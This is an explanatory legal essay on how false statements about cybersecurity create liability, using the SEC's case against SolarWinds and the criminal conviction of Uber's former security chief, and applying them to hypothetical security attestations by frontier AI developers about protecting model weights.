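# Legal liability for false claims about cybersecurity, and its use against AI developers

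## How a false statement about security becomes unlawful

Companies and their executives can face lawsuits, agency orders and criminal charges for making false statements about their defences against hackers or concealing facts about breaches. No single American statute covers this, so regulators, prosecutors and private plaintiffs use general laws against fraud, deception and obstruction. They treat security claims much as they would a company's claims about its earnings. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, sued the software maker SolarWinds and its security chief under securities law. Federal prosecutors charged Uber's former security chief under an obstruction statute, and a jury convicted him.

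Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make security claims too. For example, a developer might tell a reviewer that it has protected its model weights against theft. The reviewer accepts this, a large training run begins, and the statement turns out to be untrue. Who can punish the developer, or the person who signed on its behalf, and for what?

### What the developer would be vouching for

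Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would still need computing power to run the model, which the report puts at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). He would also need the architecture, the structure that engineers choose before training starts, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and he might be able to infer it from them. The gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one matters more than the exact prices, which are a couple of years old. The stolen copy would also run without the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

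RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. It also pointed out that if such models become important to national security, a company's private view of its own defences affects people far outside the company. Those people have reason to want something firmer than the company's general assurance.

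One candidate is an attestation, a signed statement that specified facts are true, which the signer intends someone else to rely on. A pre-training attestation would be one about security that a developer gives a reviewer before starting a large training run. No American or European law appears to require one today. California's law on frontier developers requires the large ones to publish how they secure unreleased weights and forbids certain false statements, but it does not require a signed statement before training. A developer that signed one now would do so by choice, or because a customer, investor or government partner required it.

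A security attestation has no standard form, so its likely contents must be inferred from what security specialists think matters. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not need free read access to the full weights, so a developer can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. It also assumed that frontier models run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice. A useful attestation might therefore list where copies of the weights will be stored, how many people will be able to read them in full, how those people log in, and what will raise an alarm if a large file starts to leave the network.

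A developer might also claim to meet a particular security level. RAND defined five levels for protecting model weights, matched to five categories of attacker, the strongest being the best-resourced state operations. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme to the techniques and know-how behind a model. Its framework is for estimating the security posture (the actual state of an organisation's defences, as opposed to its written policies) that a defender would probably need to protect a given asset from an attacker of a given strength. A claim of strong security is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the asset and the attacker. But a claimed level is harder to prove false than a list of controls. RAND based its benchmarks on interviews with 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed sharply, so "we meet level 3" mixes checkable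 facts with a judgement about what would stop a given attacker.

Before the run starts, the weights worth stealing do not exist, but the signer can state facts about the systems that will hold them and promise to run those systems in a certain way. Courts generally treat facts and promises differently. A statement of present fact is false if it was untrue when made, while a broken promise is ordinarily a fraud only if the speaker never meant to keep it. If a developer turns out to have given more people access, the statement "the access list has twenty names on it" is therefore easier for the reviewer to challenge legally than "we will restrict access to twenty people".

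### Five questions

Whatever the statute, disputes over a security statement come down to much the same questions:

1. Was the statement false or misleading?
2. Was it material?
3. What did the speaker know?
4. To whom did the speaker make it?
5. Who may enforce the law, and with what penalty?

To be false, a statement about security must first be specific enough to disprove. Two invented examples show the difference. "We take security seriously" describes an attitude, and no particular fact would refute it. "Every administrator account uses a hardware key" (a small physical device that the user must plug in or tap to log in) is false if even one account uses only a password. Courts call the first kind of statement puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on, and do not treat it as false. The SolarWinds judge applied this distinction in July 2024. Downes, Friedlander and Prager,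 in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, report that he dismissed the claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery, but allowed those based on a detailed security statement on the company's website to go forward. (Their law firm had filed a brief urging dismissal of another part of the case, so their approval of the ruling deserves some discount, but their account of the decision is detailed and quotes the judge throughout.) The rule rewards vagueness, so a reviewer who wants a statement with legal weight has to ask for specific wording that the developer's lawyers will want to soften.

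A literally accurate statement can also mislead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 protection of its weights and only level 2 for its algorithmic insights. If that developer wrote "we operate at security level 4", a reviewer would probably assume that both were protected at that level.

A false statement must also be material, meaning that it matters to the decision of the person who received it. In a securities case that person is a reasonable investor, and in a consumer case it is someone deciding whether to use a product. For a pre-training attestation it would be the reviewer deciding whether to object to the run. In the hardware-key example, suppose that three of the developer's forty administrator accounts lack a key. The error is probably material if those three accounts can reach the servers that store the weights, but probably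 not if they administer the cafeteria's booking system. The developer's plans also affect materiality. RAND left openly released models out of its analysis because guarding particular copies achieves nothing once anyone can download the model. A developer that had already announced an open release could argue, for the same reason, that its reviewer had little reason to care about the error.

Fraud requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. This means knowing that the statement was false or, under many statutes, being reckless about whether it was true. Three people might sign the same false sentence about hardware keys. The first has read the audit that contradicts it, and so has scienter. The second has the audit in her inbox and knows that it covers administrator logins, but signs without opening it. She may well have scienter. The third asked the right team, got a confident wrong answer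 and had no reason to doubt it. That person almost certainly lacks scienter. Some enforcers, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, can act against a deceptive claim without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

The audience largely determines which law applies. Securities law covers statements that reach investors, the FTC's rules cover statements to consumers, and the False Claims Act covers statements made to get paid on a government contract. The False Claims Act also lets a private whistleblower sue for the government and keep a share of the money. Private auditors and evaluators don't fit neatly into any of these categories. A developer that lied to one would more likely face a claim for breach of contract or ordinary fraud, and the auditor would normally have to show a loss. SolarWinds argued that investors could not sue over its security statement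 because it was written for customers. The judge disagreed, since false statements on public websites can support a securities fraud claim. Downes and colleagues add that publishing the statement voluntarily did not protect the company at that stage of the case either. A developer that posts its attestation online, or quotes it in a fundraising deck, may therefore also be making the statement to investors.

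### Weak security, false statements and hidden breaches

Having weak security, misstating it and hiding a breach are legally distinct, though people often confuse them. Any of the three can occur without the others. A company can have poor defences and admit it, have good defences and lie about one of them, or suffer a breach through bad luck and then hide it.

No general American law forbids weak security. Narrower duties come from contracts, rules for particular industries and the FTC's power over unfair business practices. In the SolarWinds case, the SEC tried to establish a broad duty, arguing that a company breaches its duty to keep proper internal accounting controls if its defences let intruders reach its assets. The judge rejected this argument, writing that the same logic would let the SEC regulate the choice of padlocks for storage sheds.

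A statement about security is false if it does not match the developer's actual security, whether or not anyone breaks in. An attestation about how model weights are protected can therefore be false even if no one ever tries to steal them. Without a theft, though, the falsehood is less likely to be discovered, and a private plaintiff would struggle to show harm. Nor does a theft prove that the attestation was false, because a capable state may get through defences that are exactly as the developer described.

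Hiding a breach is unlawful when there is a duty to disclose it, which may come from a statute, a contract or an open investigation. Without such a duty, staying silent is often legal. US state breach-notification laws mostly concern personal data, which model weights are not, so an AI developer that had only its weights stolen might not have to notify the public under those laws.

The Uber case contained all three. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), hackers found login keys in the company's code, much as an earlier intruder had. The security chief approved statements to the FTC that stored data was encrypted when some of it was not, and Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to sign an agreement that described their theft as research. The security chief was not charged with running a badly defended network. The jury convicted him of obstruction and of misprision, which is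 knowing of a felony and concealing it.

### From accusation to finding

In a civil suit, a private party or an agency asks a court to award money or to order the defendant to stop doing something. The plaintiff generally has to show that its version of events is more likely true than not, and a defendant who loses is not sentenced to prison.

The regulator itself issues an agency order, usually with the company's agreement. A consent order is a settlement that binds the company in future, and the agency can enforce it if the company breaks it. Companies commonly sign without admitting anything, so the order is better evidence of what the agency alleged than of what happened. An agency may also reopen a settlement before it is final. The FTC had accepted a consent agreement with Uber when it learned that the company had hidden a breach, so it withdrew its acceptance and drew up a new agreement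 with additional reporting obligations.

Only prosecutors can bring federal criminal charges, and they must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt. The Ninth Circuit listed three elements of obstructing an agency proceeding under 18 U.S.C. 1505: a proceeding was pending before a federal department or agency, the defendant knew of it, and he intentionally and corruptly tried to influence, obstruct or impede it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight if the offense involves terrorism. A developer that misled a private auditor while no agency had a proceeding open would not violate this statute. If the reviewer were a federal agency, prosecutors could use 18 U.S.C. 1001, which makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to the federal government about something material, whether or not an investigation is under way.

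How far a case got matters as much as what kind it was. A civil case opens with a complaint, which is a set of accusations. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, in effect arguing that the alleged facts would not break the law even if they were true. The judge assumes those facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. If some claims survive, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, and either side may ask for judgment without a trial because no real dispute of fact remains. If a dispute does remain, a jury or a judge hears the evidence and makes findings of fact. Many cases settle long before then.

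No court decided whether SolarWinds's website statement was true. When the judge wrote in 2024 of deficiencies that were "not only glaring" but long-standing, he was describing the SEC's allegations. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), a notice dated 20 November, announced that the agency and the defendants had jointly asked to end the case with prejudice, meaning that the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. The notice gave the agency's own discretion as the reason. The 2024 ruling is still useful for showing what counts as fraud on a given set of facts, but it is not proof of those facts.

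The Uber verdict is a finding by jurors who heard the evidence. The appeals court did not retry the facts. To decide whether the evidence was sufficient, it asked whether a rational jury could have reached the verdict, reading the record in the light most favourable to the prosecution. It upheld the conviction, and in November 2025 it refused to rehear the case. The appeals court's published decisions bind the federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The SolarWinds ruling came from a single trial judge in New York, and other judges do not have to follow it.

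## The SEC's case against SolarWinds and its security chief

SolarWinds, based in Austin, Texas, sells software that organisations use to manage their computer networks. Its main product, Orion, needs broad access to a customer's servers to monitor them, so customers who install it depend on SolarWinds's security as well as their own. In late 2017 the company published a description of its security, titled "Security Statement", on its website.

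The SEC's *Complaint* quoted several claims from that page that were specific enough to check. SolarWinds wrote that its password policy covered all applicable systems and databases, that it enforced complex passwords, and that it set access to sensitive data on a "least privilege necessary basis", meaning that each employee can reach only what the job requires. It also wrote that it monitored its networks, followed a secure development lifecycle (security checks at each stage of writing software), and followed the Cybersecurity Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST.

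According to the SEC, Timothy Brown, the vice-president in charge of security, was responsible for the page. He took the title of chief information security officer (CISO) only in 2021, after the attack that made the case famous.

### What employees wrote internally

The SEC built its case mostly from the company's own documents. In 2018 an engineer warned in a presentation that the remote access set-up was "not very secure" and that an intruder could do almost anything before anyone noticed. That October, the month SolarWinds returned to the stock market, Brown wrote in his own presentation that the company's critical assets were in a very vulnerable state. In 2019 he wrote that access to critical systems and data was inappropriate. The SEC also alleged that SolarWinds routinely gave employees administrator rights they did not need, contrary to the principle of least privilege.

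The best-known password allegation concerns a server that SolarWinds used to distribute software. In November 2019 an outside researcher told the company that he had found the server's password, "solarwinds123", on the public internet.

The allegation about the NIST framework was weaker. In 2019 SolarWinds staff compared the company's controls with a list of 325 that the US government expects of some cloud suppliers, and by the SEC's account they recorded a programme in place for only 21. SolarWinds replied publicly that the SEC had confused two NIST documents. The 325 controls come from a much more demanding catalogue than the voluntary framework named on the website, and a company can follow the framework without meeting all of them. No judge ruled on the point. Because the framework lets each company choose its own targets, a company's claim to follow it is hard to disprove, even when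 the company scores badly in an assessment.

### Sunburst

The SEC alleged that hackers entered SolarWinds's network in January 2019 through the remote-access weakness that the engineer had described, using stolen login details on a device that the company did not manage. They stayed in the network for almost two years. In early 2020 they slipped malicious code into updates for SolarWinds's Orion software, and up to 18,000 customers received the altered updates from the company. The code, later named Sunburst, created a backdoor into each customer's network, which the hackers used against a small share of them. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices* counts dozens of companies and at least nine government agencies among those targets. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

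Two customers noticed unusual activity involving Orion before SolarWinds did. In the spring of 2020 the US Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, saw a server running Orion contact an unknown website. In October the security company Palo Alto Networks reported similar behaviour. SolarWinds investigated both incidents but did not find the cause. According to the SEC, a SolarWinds employee told Palo Alto Networks that SolarWinds had seen nothing like it before, then admitted in a message to a colleague that this was a lie.

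In December 2020 a third customer, the security company FireEye, traced a break-in on its own network to Orion and told SolarWinds. Two days later, on 14 December, SolarWinds disclosed the attack in a filing with the SEC. Its shares fell by about a quarter in two days.

### The complaint

The SEC (2023) announced its suit on 30 October 2023, charging both the company and Brown with fraud and internal control failures. The suit covered the period from the 2018 share offering onward, including two years of statements before the attack and the disclosure after it. *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the suit as the SEC's first to allege intentional fraud over cybersecurity disclosure, its first to treat weak cybersecurity as a failure of accounting controls, and its first against a CISO. The firm represented former government officials who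 filed a brief supporting dismissal.

The SEC wanted a permanent injunction, repayment of gains with interest, and civil penalties. It also asked the court to bar Brown from serving as an officer or director of a public company, according to the National Law Review.

In February 2024 the SEC amended its complaint, adding inadequate network monitoring to the original allegations of poor practice in software development, passwords and access. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) also called the failures "longstanding", "repeated" and "years-long", words missing from the matching passage of the first version. The change made legal sense because years of unrepaired failures contradict a general description of company policy, whereas one weak password on one server hardly does.

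In their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2024), SolarWinds and Brown asked the judge to dismiss the whole case. The SEC replied that the falsehoods in the Security Statement "could alone support the SEC's fraud claims", as quoted in Communications Litigation Today's *SEC Urges Denial of SolarWinds’ Motion to Dismiss Amended Fraud Complaint* (2024), and that there was much more to its case. The judge agreed with the SEC about the Security Statement but rejected nearly all of the rest of its case.

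### The ruling of July 2024

Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal trial court in Manhattan issued an opinion on 18 July 2024. Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he took the SEC's allegations as true.

#### The Security Statement

The judge let the fraud claims over the Security Statement go ahead. He focused on its claims about access controls and passwords, and found the allegations about access especially strong. If the SEC was right, he wrote, the company had made sustained misrepresentations, "many amounting to flat falsehoods". The SEC alleged that SolarWinds told the public that employees got only the access they needed, while its staff were recording that they got far more.

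The judge did not have to rule separately on network monitoring, software development or the NIST framework, because a court reads a document like this as a whole and the two well-supported subjects were enough to sustain the SEC's claim. The opinion therefore does not establish that loosely claiming to follow a security framework is fraud.

The judge had little difficulty with materiality. SolarWinds sold software to organisations for which computer security was paramount, so investors would care a great deal whether the company could protect itself. The same inaccurate sentence on a furniture maker's website might not have mattered to its shareholders.

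#### Brown's state of mind

Most of the fraud charges required the SEC to show scienter, and a complaint must allege facts that support a strong inference of it. Plaintiffs usually do this by showing that the speaker had information that contradicted his public statements. The SEC alleged that Brown was responsible for the Security Statement, received warnings about access and passwords, and wrote some of those warnings himself. The judge found these allegations sufficient because, if they were true, Brown either knew that the statement misdescribed the company or was reckless in ignoring that it did.

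A company knows things only through its people, so a court must decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from SEC v. SolarWinds Motion to Dismiss Hearing*, the two sides argued over whether the case rested on Brown's state of mind alone or also on what other people at SolarWinds knew. The judge attributed Brown's knowledge to the company because he was the executive responsible for security and for the page.

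The SEC needed to prove only negligence for its claims under some anti-fraud provisions of the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of securities. Even if a jury had believed that Brown honestly thought the page was accurate, it could still have asked whether a reasonably careful security chief would have left it up.

The SEC also alleged that Brown signed internal certificates about the adequacy of the company's cybersecurity controls, and that senior executives relied on them when they prepared SolarWinds's filings. The judge dismissed the claims about those filings for other reasons, so he did not need to decide what liability a person might face for signing such a certificate.

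#### The scheme claim

The SEC charged the defendants with a scheme to defraud as well as with making false statements. A scheme charge can reach people who helped to deceive others with a statement but were not its "maker", the person with ultimate authority over it. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) the Supreme Court held that someone who knowingly passes on another person's false statement can be liable for a scheme. Three years later the federal appeals court that covers New York held, in a case against the mining company Rio Tinto, that scheme liability requires some deceptive conduct beyond the false statement itself.

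SolarWinds argued that the SEC had charged the same statement twice. The judge let the scheme claim survive because the SEC had also alleged that the defendants distributed the statement, by keeping it online for years and referring customers to it when they asked about security. An executive who forwards a security document he knows to be false could therefore face a scheme claim even if a colleague wrote it.

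#### Blog posts, podcasts and press releases

Brown had also promoted the company's security in blog posts, podcasts and press releases. In one typical passage, SolarWinds wrote that it placed a premium on the security of its products. The judge ruled that these statements were puffery, although the same internal documents contradicted them. Brown's knowledge did not help the SEC, because a speaker who privately believes that his company's security is poor does not commit fraud by saying that it cares deeply about security. No reasonable investor would rely on such a statement.

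#### Risk factors

Public companies must tell investors about the risks they face. SolarWinds had warned in its filings that hackers, including sophisticated ones working for governments, might break into its systems and cause serious damage. The SEC argued that this warning was boilerplate, and that it was misleading because the company already knew about specific weaknesses.

The judge disagreed. He said the warning described the kind of attack that later happened and how badly it could hurt the business, and that the law did not require SolarWinds to list its individual flaws. He also said that very specific warnings can backfire because attackers read them too.

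As a fallback, the SEC argued that SolarWinds should have updated the warning after the reports from the US Trustee Program and Palo Alto Networks. The judge rejected this as hindsight. The two incidents turned out to be early sightings of Sunburst, but SolarWinds had investigated each without finding out what had happened, and on the alleged facts it had not understood that they were part of one large attack.

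#### The filing after the attack

In its disclosure of 14 December 2020, SolarWinds wrote that the malicious code could potentially allow an attacker to compromise a server. The SEC objected to "could" because the company already knew of three customers whose servers hackers had compromised or tried to compromise.

The judge read the filing as a whole. Two days after learning of the attack, SolarWinds had reported that up to 18,000 customers might have installed the altered software and that its investigation was at an early stage. In his view investors had received the central message, and the plunge in the share price suggested that they had understood it. He allowed more room for imperfect wording in a filing made in the first days of an emergency than in a web page left unchanged for years.

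#### Internal accounting controls

The SEC's most ambitious claim relied on a statute that Congress passed in 1977, after investigators found that American companies had disguised foreign bribes in their books. The statute requires public companies to keep "internal accounting controls" that give reasonable assurance that, among other things, people gain access to the company's assets only with management's authorisation.

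The SEC reasoned that SolarWinds's source code was an asset, probably its most valuable one, and that the company's controls must have been inadequate because hackers gained access to the code without authorisation. In Jenner & Block's account of the argument, cybersecurity policies are part of how managers look after shareholders' property.

On its own, the phrase about access to assets can have that meaning, but the judge read it with the rest of the list. The other items concern recording transactions, preparing financial statements and checking the records against what the company actually owns, and "accounting" qualifies the whole list. He concluded that the statute covers controls that catch errors and irregularities in the accounts. That excludes a login system, even though a weak one can be disastrous. He added that the SEC's reading would let it regulate not only padlocks but also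 the safety of a water park's slides, because customer goodwill is an asset.

A month earlier the SEC had used this theory in a settlement of about $2.1 million with the printing company R.R. Donnelley & Sons, over its response to a ransomware attack. Because Donnelley settled, no judge examined the theory until the SolarWinds case, where the judge rejected it. If other courts follow him, the theft of a model's weights would not in itself put an AI developer in breach of this statute, even if the weights were worth more than all its other assets.

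#### Disclosure controls

Public companies must also have procedures that bring important information to the people who write their filings. At SolarWinds, staff scored each security incident, and incidents that scored above a certain level went to senior management, who considered whether to disclose them. The SEC argued that staff had scored the reports from the US Trustee Program and Palo Alto Networks too low, so the reports never reached senior management.

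The judge accepted for the sake of argument that the scores were wrong, but two wrong scores did not make the procedure defective. The rule requires a reasonable system, and people will sometimes misapply one. To bring a better claim, the SEC would have needed to allege a design flaw or a pattern of errors.

### An ending without a finding

The surviving part of the case was small but serious, because the SEC could now gather evidence about the Security Statement. In April 2025 SolarWinds and Brown asked for judgment without a trial. Their main argument, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Reach Settlement in Cybersecurity Case* (2025), was that the company had implemented the policies the statement described. Law360's *SolarWinds Seeks Final Win Over SEC's 'Face-Saving' Case* (Perera, 2025) quoted the company's view that the suit had "devolved into a face-saving exercise."

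The SEC opposed the motion in June, relying heavily on what the defendants had written. Brown had explained some of his alarming phrases as hyperbole. In a passage reproduced in MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025), the SEC answered that this explanation "only underscores" the need for a jury to judge his credibility.

Both sides' evidence could have been accurate, because a company can have a least-privilege policy and follow it when setting up new accounts while hundreds of old accounts keep rights they should have lost. The statement that "access controls are set on a least privilege basis" would then be true, despite a few hundred exceptions, if it describes the company's normal procedure, but false if it describes the state of the accounts. The court did not have to choose between these readings in its 2024 ruling, because the SEC had alleged failures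 so widespread that the statement would have been false on either. At trial, the number of exceptions would have mattered a great deal. A signer can leave much less room for dispute by writing something more specific, such as "we have reviewed every account with access to this server, and 14 people can log in."

In early July 2025, with the motion still pending, the parties told the judge that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, which the SEC's commissioners would have to approve. They did not announce terms. Paul Atkins had become SEC chairman in April, and Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, who had criticised the agency's earlier cybersecurity cases, were still commissioners.

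The case ended on 20 November with a dismissal and no announced penalty. The SEC said its decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case", so it remains free to sue other companies over similar web pages. It did not concede that the Security Statement was accurate, that Brown had acted honestly or that its legal theory was wrong. SolarWinds and Brown made no admission either. The dismissal protects only SolarWinds and Brown. It also means that no appeals court reviewed the 2024 opinion, including the parts that security chiefs or the SEC disliked.

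### Do such suits punish candour?

The day the complaint was filed, SolarWinds's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, called it "alarming" and warned that it would discourage companies from sharing information about threats and drive security professionals out of their jobs. A group of CISOs filed a brief supporting the motion to dismiss, and many in the profession had the same worry. Security staff are supposed to look for problems and describe them bluntly, and a frightening slide is often the only way to get a budget. If those slides are used years later as evidence of fraud, staff will write milder ones or raise problems by phone instead.

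The objection has some force, because the most damaging evidence against Brown was his own writing. If he had never written down his worries, the SEC would have found it much harder to allege scienter. His defence that he was exaggerating also makes more sense to people who have had to request funding than it might to a jury.

The SEC answered that it had sued over the public description of the company's security. Gurbir Grewal, then its director of enforcement, accused SolarWinds and Brown of painting "a false picture" of the company's controls. On that view, people can write blunt internal warnings without being liable, as long as they don't claim the opposite in public. The SEC did not charge the engineer who called the remote-access system "not very secure". According to the National Law Review, the SEC also accused Brown of failing to raise the problems sufficiently inside the company,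 an accusation that gives security chiefs a reason to warn more.

The ruling supports the SEC on this point more than its critics usually acknowledge. The internal warnings did not lead to liability where there was no specific public claim. The judge had the same warnings before him when he dismissed the SEC's claims over the podcasts and the risk factors.

That still leaves security chiefs in an awkward position, because in most companies the same person writes the internal warnings and approves the public statement, as Brown did. He could have corrected the page or taken it down, but deleting a paragraph about access controls invites customers to ask why. It would help a little if someone else signed the public statement after reading the internal reports, though that person would then know about the same problems. A better protection is to compare the reports with the statement on a schedule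 and record each correction, which gives the executive a good defense against a charge of recklessness.

### Four settlements and the rules since

The SEC kept pursuing cases related to Sunburst after the July ruling. On 22 October 2024 it announced settlements with four companies breached in the same campaign, over how each had described its breach to investors.

| Company | Penalty | What the SEC alleged |
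|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | It disclosed access to a limited number of emails and left out at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It knew of the intrusion but described its risks in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | It did not disclose what kind of code the hackers took or how many encrypted login credentials they reached |

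None of the four companies admitted or denied the findings. Unisys paid the most, and the SEC also charged it with deficient disclosure controls. Peirce and Uyeda dissented, accusing their colleagues of second-guessing the companies and demanding details that investors did not need.

The allegations against Unisys and Check Point resemble the risk-factor claim that the judge had dismissed three months earlier. But SolarWinds had warned of an attack without realising that one was under way, whereas the SEC alleged that Unisys and Check Point knew hackers had already been inside their systems. Courts have long treated it as misleading to warn that something might happen when it already has. The case against Mimecast was more debatable, because the company had disclosed the theft of code, and the dispute was over how much detail it had to give.

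SolarWinds and the four companies made their disclosures before the SEC had a rule devoted to cybersecurity. It adopted one in July 2023, three months before it sued SolarWinds. The rule required public companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it was material, and to describe in each annual report how they manage cyber risk and who oversees it. In February 2025, the SEC set up a new Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit and listed fraudulent disclosure about cybersecurity by public companies among its priorities. In May 2025, banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal the incident-reporting requirement, arguing that early disclosure helps attackers.

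The annual description gives the SEC something like a Security Statement from every public company, in a document plainly meant for investors. A privately held AI developer does not file those reports, but the general ban on securities fraud still applies when it sells shares, including privately to a few large investors. Those investors may well ask how it protects its weights.

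## The criminal conviction of Uber's security chief

The SolarWinds case ended without any finding about Timothy Brown, but in October 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, who had run security at the ride-hailing company Uber, of two felonies. The main official account of his conduct is the Ninth Circuit's amended opinion of 12 November 2025, parts of which his lawyers dispute.

### Two breaches and one inquiry

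In 2014 a hacker found a login key for Uber's cloud storage in public code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The hacker used the key to download sensitive information about tens of thousands of drivers. In March 2015 the FTC began investigating how Uber protected personal data and whether it had deceived people about those protections.

Uber hired Sullivan as its chief security officer the next month. He had been a federal prosecutor and a founding member of a unit that handled computer hacking cases. He gave FTC staff a presentation on Uber's security programme and supervised at least two of the company's official statements to the agency. On 4 November 2016 he testified to the FTC under oath about encryption, among other things.

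Ten days later he received an anonymous email that led his team to discover a second breach. In October, hackers had got into Uber's private GitHub account, found keys to the same cloud storage in its code, and downloaded unencrypted files. The files included the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. According to the FTC (2018), they also included more than 25 million names with email addresses and 22 million names with mobile phone numbers.

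Sullivan's team quickly saw the difficulty. The trial judge, William Orrick, described the evidence in a January 2023 order, reproduced in Sullivan's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). One comment in the log that staff kept of their response read, "Joe was just deposed on this specific topic". Sullivan commented that the breach might play very badly given the company's earlier assertions, which a witness took to mean its assertions to the FTC. He told a deputy, "This can't get out."

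Up to this point he had probably committed no crime, and he was prosecuted for what he did afterward. He did not know about the second breach when he testified, and his lawyers say nobody has ever accused him of testifying untruthfully.

### The agreement with the hackers

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. Uber's programme normally paid no more than $10,000. Craig Clark, an Uber lawyer who reported to Sullivan, testified that Sullivan asked him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" Clark came up with a theory that treated the hackers as Uber's employees or agents, so that the company would not have to disclose the incident. Sullivan told him they would go ahead on that basis.

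Uber paid the hackers $100,000. In return, they signed a non-disclosure agreement in which they promised to delete the data and tell nobody about it. The agreement also falsely stated that they had not taken or stored any data. According to Clark, Sullivan came up with that statement and said it would stay when Clark told him it was wrong. The false statement is harder to defend than the payment, because a company might reasonably pay thieves to delete its customers' data, but the customers gain nothing from a document that denies the theft.

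Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel, but he told other employees that he had. He then approved new statements to the FTC that the private data in Uber's cloud storage was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. He also did not correct the company's earlier statements about encryption. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* (2023), he learned during settlement negotiations that the FTC was relying on false information from Uber, but he did not alert the agency or the company's lawyers.

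The FTC announced a proposed settlement in August 2017, still unaware of the second breach. (The Justice Department dates the settlement to summer 2016, which cannot be right, because the second breach had not happened by then.) That autumn Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Sullivan told him about the breach but said the hackers had downloaded no data. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach in November 2017.

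The FTC withdrew the settlement and in April 2018 announced a stricter one, with a revised complaint that covered the second breach. The new order required Uber to notify the agency of certain future incidents and to keep certain records of bug bounty reports. Uber also had to hand over every outside audit of its privacy programme, while the earlier settlement had required only the first. Once the order was final, each violation could cost the company up to $41,484.

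### The charges that reached the jury

Prosecutors charged Sullivan in September 2020 with obstructing the FTC's proceeding and with misprision, for concealing the hackers' felony. In December 2021 they added three counts of wire fraud, the crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by deception. They alleged that he concealed the breach partly so Uber could keep collecting service fees from its drivers.

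In June 2022 the judge, in the federal trial court in San Francisco (the Northern District of California), refused to dismiss the wire fraud counts. He accepted that lies told to people other than the drivers could form part of a scheme to defraud the drivers, but he would not let prosecutors base the fraud on silence alone. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that he had expressed misgivings about the counts at a hearing earlier that month. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses wire fraud charges against former Uber security chief* (2022) reported that prosecutors asked him to drop them on 27 July.

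The dropped wire fraud counts were the only ones that treated Uber's drivers as victims of a deception. Without them, the jury did not have to decide whether Sullivan had defrauded anyone outside the government, so his conviction does not establish that hiding a breach from the public is a crime.

#### Obstruction

Prosecutors could easily prove two of the three elements of obstruction under 18 U.S.C. 1505. The judge told the jury that an open FTC investigation counts as a pending proceeding, and nobody disputed that Sullivan knew about this one. The remaining question was whether he had intentionally and corruptly tried to obstruct it. Under 18 U.S.C. 1515(b), "corruptly" means acting with an improper purpose, which includes making a misleading statement or withholding information, so an executive can obstruct an inquiry without saying anything false.

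An attempt to obstruct does not have to succeed to be a crime. Obstruction also does not have to be the main aim, as long as it is a substantial one. This mattered because Sullivan plainly had other reasons for secrecy. One of Uber's former lawyers testified that Sullivan had explained the payment as a way to spare the company embarrassment. Under the judge's instructions, that motive did not excuse him if he also meant to keep the FTC from finding out.

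#### Misprision of a felony

Misprision, under 18 U.S.C. 4, carries up to three years in prison. Prosecutors had to prove five things:

1. Someone committed a federal felony, here the hackers' break-in.
2. Sullivan knew about it.
3. He knew that it was a felony.
4. He did not report it to the federal authorities.
5. He took some active step to conceal it.

A company that is hacked and doesn't report it to the FBI does not commit misprision by that alone, because the crime also requires an active step to conceal the felony. Sullivan's active steps were paying the hackers and binding them to silence by agreement. Misprision does not require an open agency proceeding.

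### The appeal

Sullivan argued on appeal that the judge had wrongly instructed the jury about obstruction, that the evidence could not support the misprision verdict, and that the jury should not have seen a guilty plea signed by one of the hackers. The Ninth Circuit rejected every argument, though it left the legal question behind one of them open.

#### The link between the conduct and the inquiry

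The first dispute was over how closely an act must be connected to a proceeding before it counts as obstruction. In *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), a case under a related statute, the defendant had lied to an FBI agent to thwart a grand jury, but the agent might never have testified before it. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. It required a "nexus", meaning that the act must have the natural and probable effect of interfering with the proceeding, and the defendant must know that it is likely to. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a man could be guilty for lying to his wife about his whereabouts because he thought an agent might interview her.

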